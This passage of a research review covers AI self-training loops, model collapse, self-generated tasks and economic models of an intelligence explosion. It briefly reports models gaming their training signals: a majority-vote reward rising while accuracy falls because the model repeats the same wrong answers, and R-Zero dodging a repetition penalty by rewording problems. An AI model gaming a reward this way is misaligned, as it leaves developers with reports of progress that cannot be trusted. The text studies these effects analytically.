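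Much of the 78% on the puzzles could be luck, which would hide real progress in reasoning. A two-person puzzle has only four possible answers and an eight-person puzzle has 256, so random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles within 32 attempts. Guessing wouldn't work on MATH500, but a model that already succeeds 94% of the time has little room to improve there. Sharpening is still a plausible explanation for these experiments, though they don't rule out some new learning.

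If the account is right, the loop has a ceiling, because it can't reinforce answers the model never produces. The models in the puzzle experiment stopped far below that ceiling. Even allowing for luck, the 4-billion-parameter model could probably produce many right answers that it failed to recognise.

Results were also modest when Qi and colleagues trained on about 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems involving tables. When they doubled the self-made data, the gains tapered off and scores on two tests fell slightly. They suspect the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though they couldn't confirm this without an answer key.

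### Loops can stall even with the right answers

Better judgment wouldn't solve every problem. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied loops that check each final answer against a known correct one, so the model doesn't judge itself. A model attempted each question in MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, ten times. They then trained the original model afresh on the correct attempts and 1,000 solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

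Even with this reliable check, accuracy rose and then declined under two older methods, STaR and ReST-EM, in a five-round test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. ReST-EM extends STaR by sampling many attempts and keeping all the correct ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to an imbalance in the data, the "Matthew effect" that Yang and colleagues describe. Even a 7-billion-parameter model found no correct solution to more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 training questions.

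To remedy this, Zhong and colleagues used the model's failed attempts. In about 70% of the questions that a model never answered correctly, it had stated the right answer partway through at least one attempt and then abandoned it. The researchers cut the reasoning at that point, asked the model for its final answer, and kept the result if it was correct. They also removed solutions with very repetitive reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then improved in all five rounds, but by shrinking amounts. Its score rose from 38.1% to 45.3%, 46.5% and 46.6% over the first three rounds. The researchers take the shrinking gains as a sign of an upper limit.

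The evidence comes from one small model on one task, and the remedy needs an answer key to determine where to cut. The remedy may also let lucky guesses through, as STaR can with yes-or-no questions. But the experiment shows that the decline under the older methods wasn't a fixed limit of the model, because a different choice of training data postponed or prevented it.

A narrow loop can also damage a model's other abilities. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with an older method that teaches it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones, then tested it on the medical questions. Its score fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. With their own method, the score stayed at about 53.5%. A developer who looked only at the mathematics score would have missed this difference.

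### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. This works surprisingly well over a single round. Zhong and colleagues had their starting models vote on the answers and used the winners as labels. Average accuracy over three model sizes and two tasks rose from 62.5% to 68.6%, compared with 69.2% with the true answers.

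Those labels stayed fixed during training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied the riskier version, in which the majority answer is updated as the model learns and the model is rewarded for matching it. On math problems, this at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answers consistently.

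The reward makes this outcome likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote, so training makes it more common. If training continues until the model always gives that answer, its average reward on the question rises from 0.4 to 1 while its accuracy falls from 30% to zero. On questions where the right answer starts out most common, training raises accuracy, which explains the early gains. The model can also earn a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every question.

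Developers could stop training before the decline begins, but they would need some questions with known answers to tell when to stop, because the model's own reward does not reveal the decline. Self-agreement is therefore an easy way to use judgment that a model already has, but it is unreliable for training a model in a loop that runs indefinitely.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on self-made data is more about lost variety than about errors. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next copy on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every generation.

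Rare material disappears first. If a phrase appears in one text out of 1,000 and the model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none will contain it. The next model then cannot learn it. Errors also accumulate from one generation to the next.

This experiment made many people think that AI systems would degenerate as generated text spread across the internet. But it mostly replaced the old data in each generation, whereas developers can keep their human text and add generated text to it. The difference is easy to calculate for a very simple "model" that estimates a single average from n samples. Let v be the variance of the estimate, meaning its expected squared error, when all the samples are real. If each generation sees only n samples from the last model, a fresh error of the same size is added every time, and after k generations the variance is kv. If each generation keeps all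 the earlier data, the new samples make up only 1/k of the total in generation k, so their error adds only v/k². The variance is then

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the variance by 10, and adding to it has multiplied it by about 1.55.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression in 2024, and Dey and Donoho extended it to a large family of statistical models the same year. The exact factor may not apply to large language models, which are more complicated, but the reason for the improvement is general, because the original data continue to constrain every new model.

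A model can avoid collapse without improving. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues, also from 2024, that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a model from benefiting as its training set grows. This is consistent with the bound above. After ten generations of adding data, the simple model has ten times as many samples but is still worse than when it started. The same amount of real data would have cut the variance to a tenth.

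Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly treated collapse as something developers can manage, though with drawbacks. Kang and colleagues (2025), cited by Qi and colleagues, found that synthetic data often stops helping, or starts doing harm, beyond a certain share of the pretraining mixture. Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would lose variety by learning from its own output, so collapse would limit it whether or not it reached their proposed introspection threshold.

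That argument applies best to a loop without selection. Neither the calculation above nor Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment included a verifier. A reliable check can reject errors before the next model learns them, although it may worsen the loss of variety by always favouring the same kind of answer. Zhong and colleagues took both standard precautions in their supervised training, mixing the 1,000 DeepSeek solutions into every round and restarting from the original model each time, but performance with the older methods still declined. Keeping good data in the mixture protects against the worst outcome but doesn't give the model anything new to learn.

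### Addition that keeps getting longer

One experiment with small models looks very different from all of these. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers of up to ten digits. They then had it solve slightly longer problems, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process with longer and longer problems. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers, and its progress showed no sign of levelling off. Similar loops worked for manipulating strings of characters and solving mazes.

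The model got no feedback on which of its answers were right. For some tasks, Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were suspiciously short, or kept only those on which several separately trained models agreed. These filters are crude, but they suited the models' errors. A model that goes wrong in a long sum tends to drop digits, which shortens the answer, and two models seldom make the same random mistake. In terms of the earlier example, most of the errors were slips rather than misconceptions.

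Addition is also unusual because longer problems require only more of the same adding and carrying. A child who can add ten-digit numbers already knows how to add 100-digit ones, and a model that has learned the procedure needs only to extend it a little further each round. The researchers could also control the difficulty exactly, so the model faced problems just beyond those it had mastered and got most of them right before training on them. The 4-billion-parameter model in the puzzle experiment had no such advantage. It initially solved 62% of the puzzles with two or three people but only 31% of those with four or five.

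The result shows that a model can sometimes get better at harder problems by training on its own unverified answers. But the researchers chose tasks in which one procedure solves problems of every size, and they set the order from easy to hard themselves. Nobody knows how to order problems in economics or military strategy the way addition problems can be ordered by number of digits. Some mathematics and programming may be more like addition, because people can build long solutions out of steps they already know how to take.

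### From small models to frontier systems

Models of up to 12 billion parameters can improve over a few rounds of training on answers they judged themselves, though the gains usually shrink with each round. This supports the view that gains are bounded, at least for loops with no outside correction. The majority-vote experiments show that a model's confidence can grow while its answers get worse, which supports part of the argument about drift.

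It's much less clear what would happen with the largest current models. The puzzle results suggest that stronger models depend less on an answer key. With revision, training on a model's own judgments gave the 1-billion-parameter model none of the improvement that true answers did, but it gave the 4-billion model 72% of it and the 12-billion model 87%. If that pattern continued, frontier models could do almost as well with their own judgments as with true answers. But three sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend, and the Qwen-1.5 results show that the gap doesn't always grow with size. Qi and colleagues also found that their 27-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on puzzle solutions ranged from 70% to 92%, depending only on how they worded its instructions.

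A frontier model is likely to find such puzzles easy, so its misconceptions will be in subjects where people also find them harder to spot. Training small models for a few rounds can't show whether a frontier model's judgment would stay ahead in those subjects. AI companies also don't have to rely on that judgment alone, because they can use programs, experiments and human experts at any point in the loop.

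Even a little outside correction may help a model a lot. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts in the first round and on true answers in the second, and it reached 53.3%. Using true answers in both rounds gave the same score, so the model's own verdicts had replaced half of the true answers without measurably lowering its performance.

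## Can self-made data carry a system beyond human knowledge?

AlphaZero surpassed the best human chess and Go players without studying human games, because it could use the rules to determine who had won. A language model with an equally reliable outside check wouldn't have to rely on its own judgments, so in principle it could learn things that no person knows. In practice, it also has to find suitable problems and solve some of them, and most subjects have no check as reliable as the rules of chess.

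### How an outside check closes the loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic ones, which apply fixed rules; learned ones, which are trained models; and hybrids. Symbolic verifiers include compilers, proof checkers and unit tests (small programs that test other programs). They don't share the model's misconceptions, and they don't change as the model learns.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python, a programming language, to check both the problems and the answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The researchers hide one of these three parts, and the model has to work it out from the other two. For example, a program that squares numbers gives 9 for the input −3. If the model is asked for an input that gives 9 and answers 3, the answer counts as correct because running the program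 on 3 also gives 9. The researchers discard programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

The same model learns to propose tasks and to solve them. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a task, the reward for proposing that task is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the model solves in one attempt out of eight, 0.125 for one that it solves in seven out of eight, and zero for an impossible task. Training therefore pushes the model towards tasks that are difficult but possible.

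A proof checker can do the same job in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe in *Nature* (2026), searches for proofs in Lean and learns from those that Lean accepts. It practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. For the hardest problems, it also trains on many variants before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached a silver medallist's score, though they needed days of computation and contestants get nine hours. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem or whether the result is worth proving.

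### Results with and without an outside check

Absolute Zero improved every model in Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons. Average scores on coding and mathematics tests rose from 35.0% to 40.7% for the Qwen2.5-Coder model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2% to 50.4% for the 7-billion one, and from 40.1% to 53.3% for the 14-billion one. The 7-billion model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. On tasks similar to those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to level off.

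The researchers call this learning with "zero data", but that applies only to the self-training. The Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of human-written code and mathematics. A Llama model that was much weaker at mathematics to begin with gained only 3.2 points. These results show that a model can write useful exercises for itself, but they don't show whether it went beyond human knowledge, because people wrote the tests and can answer them.

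*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also invents its own problems, but it has no outside check. It starts with two copies of a model. One writes mathematics problems, and the other answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the system keeps a problem for training if three to seven of the ten answers match it. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics tests, according to the paper's main table (its abstract reports a slightly smaller gain). The same table gives 46.4% for Absolute Zero with that model, so voting worked better than checking answers with Python over a few rounds.

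Then performance fell. The problems had become harder and the vote less reliable. Using GPT-4o's answers as the standard, Huang and colleagues found that the majority answer was right for 79% of the problems in the first round and 63% in the third. Wrong labels weren't the only cause, because a smaller model began to decline while its labels were still more accurate than the ones that were improving the 4-billion-parameter model.

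Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds. They measured the 4-billion-parameter model at 46.2% at the start, 49.1% at its peak in the third round and 34.6% at the end. They found that many of the problems R-Zero generated had become impossible to answer because they lacked necessary conditions or contained contradictory assumptions. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps problems on which the model's answers partly agree, since these should be of medium difficulty. But meaningless problems also produce scattered answers, and in the fifth round only 27.6% of the problems that passed the filter were valid.

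To test whether the invalid problems did any harm, Li and colleagues trained one model on a set of 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model scored 46.5%, barely above its starting level, and the second scored 49.9%. R-Zero's problems also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training problems in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalizes similar wording, but the model could avoid the penalty by writing the same problem in different words.

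Li and colleagues then taught the solver to reject invalid problems and used a frozen copy of the base model to check for repetition. With these changes, the model stayed above its starting level for ten rounds and finished with its best score, 51.9%. But it had scored above R-Zero's peak of 49.1% in every round, including the first, so the last nine rounds together added less than three points. The method also depended on outside help, because the solver learned to recognize invalid problems from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows how to prevent a collapse, but gives little evidence of open-ended improvement.

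### Learning from simulators

A simulator can answer questions that no experiment could settle, such as how a particular patient would have done under a different treatment. Suppose a program calculates the size of a tumour as 10, plus the patient's growth factor, minus 3 times the dose of a drug. A patient who took no drug has a tumour of size 14, so the growth factor must be 4. Running the program again with the same growth factor and a dose of 2 gives a size of 8. A developer can ask a model what size the tumour would have been with that dose and check its answer against the program's.

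*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, May 2026) had language models write simulators like this, adding one variable at a time up to ten. It then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct answers, as in STaR. The variables had meaningless names to keep the model from relying on prior knowledge. The model's accuracy on new simulators of this type rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.5. Its accuracy on medical simulators, which were not in its training data, rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5.

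In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about as much from simulators it had written itself as from simulators written by GPT-5. Astorga and colleagues call this "one-step bootstrapping". They didn't go on to have the improved model write better simulators and learn from those. They found no plateau as they added training data, but they expect further gains to depend on the model's capacity and on how varied and accurate the simulators are.

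A simulator also gives reliable evidence only about itself. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug shrinks tumours, it may write that error into the simulator, and every run will then show the drug working. Practice in a simulator can teach a model to reason better about causes, but discovering which causes exist in the world requires evidence from outside the simulator.

### New ability, or old ability more often?

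Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a reliable check teaches a model anything new or mostly sharpens what it can already do, as self-judged training seemed to do in the puzzle experiments. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 but not pass@k for large k. The trained model gave right answers more often, but with enough attempts the original model could solve about as many problems, and sometimes more.

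A common training method, GRPO, helps explain this. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail every attempt in about 99.2% of groups of eight, so it would rarely learn from such problems, even though it could learn the most from them.

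Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 percentage points. The average rose by 9.8 points when the researchers first gave each model worked solutions to 20 problems in each round, chosen from the edge of its ability. This small amount of outside teaching extended the range of problems the models could solve. Cai and colleagues also cite researchers who found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend this range.

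However, luck can inflate pass@256, as it may have inflated the puzzle scores. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the tests used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices that reinforcement learning changes. They had a base model write solutions, but replaced its preferred next token wherever a version trained with reinforcement learning preferred a different one, which was about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% in a single attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

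This seems to support the view that the ability was already there, since the base model wrote 96% of the text. But reinforcement learning did more than make likely answers likelier. It taught the model to make a few decisions that the base model would rarely make by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which in their tests weighted whole answers by the fourth power of their probability, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, an easier test, this raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, still well below the trained model's 84.4%, and there was no consistent gain on AIME. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that power sampling beats simpler ways of favouring likely tokens only when the base model already suits the task fairly well.

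Self-training that only makes a model's existing successes more frequent may still give it abilities that are new in practice. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model already gets each of them right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts, so the proof is practically out of reach. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 35% of the time. This only works if the model can practise the steps separately, and practice can't supply a step that the model never finds.

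### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published on 8 September, considers what happens when AI systems become better at research than the people whose work they learned from. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three ways in which data can run short:

- Data quantity: developers need more examples like those they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
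- Data quality: they need better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- Data coverage: they need examples of knowledge or skills that are missing altogether. For instance, they may have finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to limit an intelligence explosion driven by better software. Better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

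Quality is a bigger problem. Developers have mostly improved their data by drawing on what people already know. They filter out poor text, build exercises in which a model has to recreate existing software, and pay specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. This works up to what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers could easily obtain from human experts or their work. Above that level, AI systems would have to construct better examples than any that exist, which is harder than copying people who already have the skill.

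Forethought thinks this would slow progress but not stop it. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data in some areas. A system could also think about a problem for a long time, then train a successor to produce the same result quickly. If every stage of progress becomes harder by about the same amount, each takes longer than it otherwise would but can still be shorter than the one before. Forethought adds that data have been getting closer to the ceiling in many fields. It considers it plausible that progress hasn't slowed in those fields, in which case the effect is probably small.

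The argument depends on the examples staying about equally hard to judge. In R-Zero, judging them became harder because the vote became less accurate as the problems became more difficult. Li and colleagues largely prevented this in a small model, and a program or proof checker can avoid it by applying the same rules in every round. In fields without such a check, judging could become harder at each stage. Forethought's case is therefore strongest for programming and mathematics and weaker for open-ended research.

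### The paradigm tax

Little has been written about a technique when it is new. Today's models learned about the transformer from the paper that introduced it and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use transformers. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, so the system's successors may be worse at working with the new technique than with the old one. Forethought calls this loss of ability the "paradigm tax".

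The inventor could write a report and add it to the next model's training data, but a few reports wouldn't be enough for models that need many examples to learn an idea. It could also write thousands of tutorials, exercises and sample programs, but this would take extra computation, and model-written text might teach less well than human text. Forethought expects the need for many examples to be a serious problem early in an explosion, when AI systems might match human researchers through speed, numbers and broad knowledge but still be much worse at learning from a few examples.

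Forethought gives two slightly different reasons why progress could still accelerate. In its summary, the tax is roughly the same for every new technique. Later, it suggests that the tax would apply only once, when developers improve a system's ability to learn from little data, after which new techniques would no longer be a special problem. This would be much better for progress, but it requires solving a major weakness of current AI. Forethought would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together more than doubled the length of an explosion. It is less confident about the period before one, when companies may need special training data for many parts of AI research.

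### From checkable to uncheckable fields

Skills that a model learns in fields where answers can be checked can help it in other fields. The table shows how models did on tasks different from the ones they practised.

| Source | Practised on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 7-billion coding model | Programs | Mathematics | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 4-billion model | Mathematics | Programming | 58.8% | 62.7% |
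| Li and colleagues, 4-billion model | Mathematics | General reasoning | 28.8% | 32.8% |
| Astorga and colleagues, 3-billion model | Simulators with meaningless variables | Medical simulators | 18.3% | 31.1% |

The first result is the most striking. When another group trained two versions of the same Qwen coding model on 22,000 coding problems selected by people, the models scored only 27.5% and 28.5% in mathematics. Self-made exercises apparently taught the model something more general than programming, or did more to bring out mathematics it had already learned.

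All of these tests have definite answers, though, even the "general reasoning" ones, which include graduate-level questions from many subjects. They measure transfer from one checkable task to another, so they don't show whether practice at programming makes a model better at choosing a research direction, writing a persuasive essay or planning a military campaign. Huang and colleagues say R-Zero would be difficult to apply to creative writing and dialogue, which have no clear standard of correctness. Forethought likewise thinks that what models learn through reinforcement learning still generalizes to new kinds of work only to a limited extent.

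Models can instead extend the range of checkable tasks by building their own training environments. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one part of the system invents visual concepts and questions, another writes code that draws the images, and a third tries to answer the questions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a system that writes its own search questions. Its developers report that it can match or beat systems trained on ready-made examples. These methods work where a model can express a task in code or look up the answer.

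Turning ordinary human knowledge into such an environment is harder. When Astorga and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model to convert a medical scale for rating strokes into a simulator, it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Stronger models should do better, but the stroke scale already consists of explicit rules for awarding points, and many important decisions have no agreed rules to convert.

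This limit matters more for Byrnes's autonomous learner than for an acceleration of AI research, much of which can be checked. The learner would have to keep improving in fields where nobody can build a reliable check, and none of these experiments shows a system doing that.

### Does a new field need new data?

Pope argued in 2023 that a system can't become competent in a new field without data from that field. Forethought answers that AI systems could first invent a much better way of learning and would then need far less data. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Similarly, people use the same brain to learn physics and medicine, though skill in one doesn't give them skill in the other.

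A system that learned as efficiently as a person would still need examples, but Forethought thinks companies could collect them quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience in that occupation. Some companies might refuse to share their data, and skills specific to one position would take longer to record. Forethought still guesses that, in competitive industries, AI could learn to automate most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

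This is a good answer to Pope for work that people already do, because they can demonstrate it. But nobody can demonstrate how to build nanotechnology that doesn't exist, so an AI system would have to learn how from existing measurements and new experiments. A better learning algorithm would reduce the number of experiments needed. If a laboratory can run 100 a week, an algorithm that needs 100 experiments instead of 10,000 could finish in one week instead of almost two years. But if the work requires ten three-month experiments, each dependent on the one before, it will still take two and a half years.

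## Does each round of improvement make the next one easier?

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement increases the research effort available, but the remaining discoveries tend to be harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Progress accelerates if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two but disagree about which numbers to put into it.

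### The standard model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A halves the computation needed to reach a given ability. Let L be research effort. In a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in general, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β).

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

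While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves if the returns parameter r, which is λ/β, is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

The table shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting level. The numbers are illustrative, and the first doubling takes four months in every case.

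| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 10.2 months | 67 months |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart at first, since the first three doublings take about 11 months when r is 1.2 and about 13 months when it is 0.8. If the pattern in the top row continued, A would become infinite after about 60 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1.

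r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, or 93% as long in the top row. If λ were 0.12 and β were 0.1, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take almost 99% as long as the last, and all ten would take about 38 months. In the faster explosion that Chan and colleagues calculated, each doubling took 76% as long as the last, which would correspond to a difference between λ and β of about 0.4.

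### Constant and growing delays

In the model, an equal delay at every stage slows an explosion without stopping it, as Forethought argues. If every step takes 50% longer, c falls by a third, but λ and β stay the same. With r at 1.2, the first doubling takes six months instead of four, the tenth takes about three, and all ten take 45 months.

Halving λ, by contrast, makes each doubling take longer than the last. If λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and β stays at 0.5, r falls to 0.6. Even if the first doubling still takes four months, the tenth takes almost 14, and all ten take about 81 months.

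A growing delay can also stop the acceleration. In the example with r at 1.2, each doubling would normally take 7% less time than the last. If an obstacle lengthened the doublings by a factor that grew by more than about 7% each time, progress would slow down. Forethought's conclusion therefore holds only if the delays from the human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax grow more slowly than that.

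### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI research program, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just balanced the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, this means that λ times the growth rate of L equalled β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

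r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L.

If research effort doubled every year while software efficiency quadrupled, efficiency would double twice for each doubling of effort, so r would be 2.

Forethought published two influential papers on this question in 2025. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2. Tadepalli compares these estimates with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues, those of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and a new one based mainly on the falling cost of running language models.

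| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

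Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. A common estimate is that the algorithmic efficiency of language models has tripled each year. Measuring effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, gives an r of about 1.25. Using the world's AI computing capacity instead, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, gives 0.92. Some of the progress attributed to people in estimates based only on staff may therefore have come from increased computing capacity.

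### Would experiments run short of computing power?

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states this objection using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery. Let K be computing power and L the amount of thinking that goes into research, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is

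[½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If it is below zero, a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. With K fixed at 1 and L growing without limit, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −1, even unlimited superhuman researchers could only double the speed of progress. The maximum is about 6 times today's speed if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if it is −0.2, and 1,024 times if it is −0.1. Near the maximum, more researchers add almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

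Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research organisation Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to about −0.4. It argued that with limits this strong, an explosion driven only by software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change the ratio by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Better researchers could design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought also finds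 it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. If so, many of the economic estimates are ruled out, but this argument is weak evidence because it relies on intuitions about the quantity in dispute.

A better argument is that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This would help less if the experiments that matter involve models close in size to the largest ones, which need more computation as AI advances. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against a rigid limit on progress, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of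 researchers grew enormously over the same period and may have made up for the shortage of experiments.

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and 32 times as fast if it is zero. A 100,000-fold increase would make progress about 20 times as fast at −0.2 and 316 times at zero, so the bottleneck would matter most in the later stages. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year, software improvements could do as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

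In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking and computing power can replace each other, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the strength of this response. If σ is above 1, scarce chips impose no absolute ceiling, and AI research accelerates if λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, research accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

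Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion. They then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. This time the estimate was −0.10, which makes no economic sense but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, adding AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without more large experiments.

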